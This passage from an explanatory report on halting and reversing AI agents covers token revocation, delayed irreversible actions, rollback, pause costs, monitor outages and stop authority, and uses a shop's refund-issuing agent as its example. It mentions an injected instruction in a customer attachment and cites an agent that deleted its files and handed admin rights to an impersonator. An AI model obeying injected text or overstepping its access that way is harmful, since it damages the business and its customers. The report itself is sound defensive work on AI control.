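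Tokens can cause another delay. Some services check with the issuer every time an agent uses a token, so they reject a withdrawn token immediately. Others check only the token's signature and expiry time, which is quicker, but they keep accepting a withdrawn token until it expires, commonly an hour after it was issued. At 95 euros a minute, a token with an hour left could add as much as 5,700 euros to the loss, compared with 475 euros for one with five minutes left.

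Short-lived tokens don't stop a bad run by themselves, because the agent can normally renew them until somebody revokes its permission to. They also make every agent depend on the server that issues them. With five-minute tokens, the whole support desk would stop within five minutes if that server went down.

An agent may have passed its access on to sub-agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal proposal, would make withdrawing the agent's credential also invalidate every credential derived from it. This wouldn't require the sub-agents to cooperate, but a service would keep accepting their credentials until it received notice of the withdrawal.

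### Holding back actions that can't be undone

*Cordon* (2026) describes software that holds back a task's irreversible actions until it has checked the task's data, permissions and pending actions together. At the shop, the agent could prepare customer 4471's refund and reply, and the software would compare both with the ticket before releasing either. This lets the monitor check the whole sequence while there is still time to prevent harm, but it doesn't make the monitor any better at recognising an unwarranted refund. Some tasks also include actions that can't be held until the end. For example, if the reply has to contain the payment reference, the refund must be issued before the agent can finish the reply.

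A fixed delay is simpler. If the shop held every large refund for 24 hours and needed 15 hours to detect and stop the bad run, it could cancel all the refunds before any money left. With a delay of four hours, the loss would be 62,700 euros. Customers would hardly notice an extra day, since card refunds often take several days. But the delay works only if the shop can spot the problem while the refunds are still waiting. If the shop notices the problem only when its bank balance falls, holding refunds for a day also postpones detection by a day.

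To decide which actions to hold back, a company needs to know which ones it can reverse. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools for agents into five classes, from tools that change nothing to tools whose effects nobody can reverse. Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 fall in that last class. This is a count of tools, not of how often agents use them, so it is compatible with Anthropic's finding that few calls are irreversible.

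The ratings are also provisional. When Sufi later reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, he agreed with 75 of the original ratings and put 67 tools in a stricter class. Both researchers work at Two Much Labs, which publishes the classification.

Asking a person before every action that is hard to reverse would have the same problems as per-action approval. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs and found that their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A simpler rule based on reading and writing would have asked 1,895 times. Their system would have stopped to ask before the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace, compared with 18 for the simpler rule, but it would have caught the 11 extra attacks only because it treated web visits as possible leaks.

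### Reversing the damage

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring exactly what existed before an agent's action. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its operator must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A refund fails the second condition once the money has arrived, because the shop needs the customer or a bank to send it back. An email containing someone's home address fails the third once an outsider has read it.

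Even when all three hold, restoring the old state can destroy newer work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on small text files that an agent had edited and someone else had then changed. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but erased the other person's changes too. Merging the versions kept those changes when they were in a different paragraph from the agent's edit, but left overlapping edits for someone to sort out. A company that restores last night's database after an agent's error would similarly lose today's orders unless it could add them back.

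When exact restoration is impossible, a company can try compensation, a new action that offsets the old one. Database researchers developed this approach in the 1980s for long transactions. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that adapt it for AI agents. SagaLLM plans a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions so that a separate agent can undo them. The shop could ask customers who received improper refunds to let it charge them again, but some would refuse or would already have spent the money.

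*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

Restoring the agent itself is much easier, because a system can always delete the latest part of its context, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out. But if the shop restores only the agent, to a point before it issued a refund, the agent may issue the refund again, a failure that *Always-On Agents* also describes. To prevent this, the shop can give each refund a unique number that the payment system accepts only once.

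### What a stop costs

Pausing an agent by mistake delays customers and takes up an employee's time. Whether an uncertain alarm justifies a pause depends on how this cost compares with the loss that the pause would prevent. Say an employee needs half an hour to investigate. If the alarm is right, pausing the agent's refunds during that time saves 2,850 euros. If it is wrong, the pause costs perhaps 20 euros, because the agent can still answer questions. Pausing is worthwhile if more than this share of alarms are right:

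20 / (20 + 2,850) ≈ 0.7%

If the shop stopped the agent completely and a false alarm cost 500 euros, the share of alarms that are correct would have to be about 15%. An alarm with a precision of 8%, like the better baseline in the opening example on detection, would therefore justify pausing the refunds but not the whole agent. This calculation leaves out the risk that staff switch off a system that keeps interrupting them, or that customers deliberately write messages that trigger pauses.

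A stop can also leave a task half finished. Suppose a customer wants to exchange a lamp, and the agent cancels the old order before placing the new one. If the shop stops the agent between these steps, the customer has no lamp on the way. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) suggests treating a task as a transaction that takes effect if it meets its conditions, and otherwise has its intermediate steps reversed or compensated for. However, an agent can't undo or finish the task once the shop has withdrawn its access. The shop needs an employee or a simple program with its own credentials to complete the exchange or restore the old order.

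Pausing one agent may not stop the harm, because other agents may carry on with the same work. If customer 4471's attachment contains an injected instruction and the shop pauses the agent that read it, the ticket system may assign the ticket to the next available agent, which then reads the same attachment. The shop should therefore hold the ticket as well. If the cause is a faulty policy, the 19 other agents will keep applying it after one is paused.

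Sub-agents are harder to stop when they are shared. In an example from Zhu and Wang, one sub-agent works under two separate authorisations. Shutting it down interrupts legitimate work, but leaving it running may let it complete a task for an agent that the company has stopped. Zhu and Wang would let the sub-agent continue only with work that the remaining authorisation supports.

### When the monitor fails

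A company also has to decide what its agents may do when the monitor is down or too slow. If they halt, every fault in the monitor interrupts work, but if they continue, harm can go unnoticed during the outage and an attacker has a reason to cause one. Heavy activity can also slow a monitor down, as Knight's staff found.

If the shop's monitor were available 99.9% of the time, it would be down for almost nine hours a year. Halting refunds during those hours would delay about 2,600 of them, which seems acceptable. Halting the entire support desk would be harder to justify, because looking up an order for a customer does little harm. The shop could let lookups continue but hold refunds and any replies that contain personal data. A simple cap may still work when a language model monitor doesn't, provided the two run on separate systems.

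Waghmare and Sufi build a similar caution into their classification. Their software puts any tool it doesn't recognise in the strictest class, and by default it does the same with any call it can't match to a known tool. If a deployment is supposed to save a file before each edit but the save fails, the edit no longer counts as reversible. This caution is sensible for an agent that edits files, but halting isn't always the safe choice. An agent that forwards urgent messages to hospital staff could do more harm by stopping than by running without a monitor for ten minutes.

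### Who may stop an agent, and how to practise it

An agent shouldn't decide for itself whether a stop command is genuine. *The Law of Stop* describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A company should send stop commands through a separate system that checks who is giving them and can stop the agent even if it ignores them. Stopping an agent also shouldn't transfer its rights to anyone or delete its files, which investigators need.

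In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Brian Golumbeck of the security company Optiv advises killing an agent that tries to leave its permitted scope, or asking someone to decide whether to allow the action. It makes sense to let far more people stop an agent than restart it. A support employee who sees strange refunds at 3 a.m. should be able to pause them without finding a manager, since a mistaken pause does little harm. Restarting the agent should require someone to explain what went wrong. For orders that trigger a warning but that staff may release, FINRA similarly recommends that employees record why they released the order and that a supervisor separately review their reasons.

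These controls need to be tested, because a written procedure doesn't show whether they work. FINRA advises brokers to test regularly whether their blocks trigger when an order exceeds a limit, and whether temporary limit increases are reversed on time. The shop could do the same by having a test agent issue improper refunds to accounts the shop controls, without telling the employees on duty. It would measure how long they took to notice, and then how long it took before the payment system rejected a refund. An "agent stopped" message isn't enough to show that refunds have stopped, because some may still be waiting in a queue.

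The drill is worth repeating at a weekend, with the monitor switched off, and with a sub-agent that has its own token. The shop can then use the measured times instead of the survey's 15 hours in the loss relation to decide whether to spend more on detection or on stopping its agents faster.

Drills can cause damage too. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test using made-up market data. One of its trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly 7.5 million dollars. It then added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and made other changes to that desk's system. But it didn't examine more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders, and the router failed ten months later.
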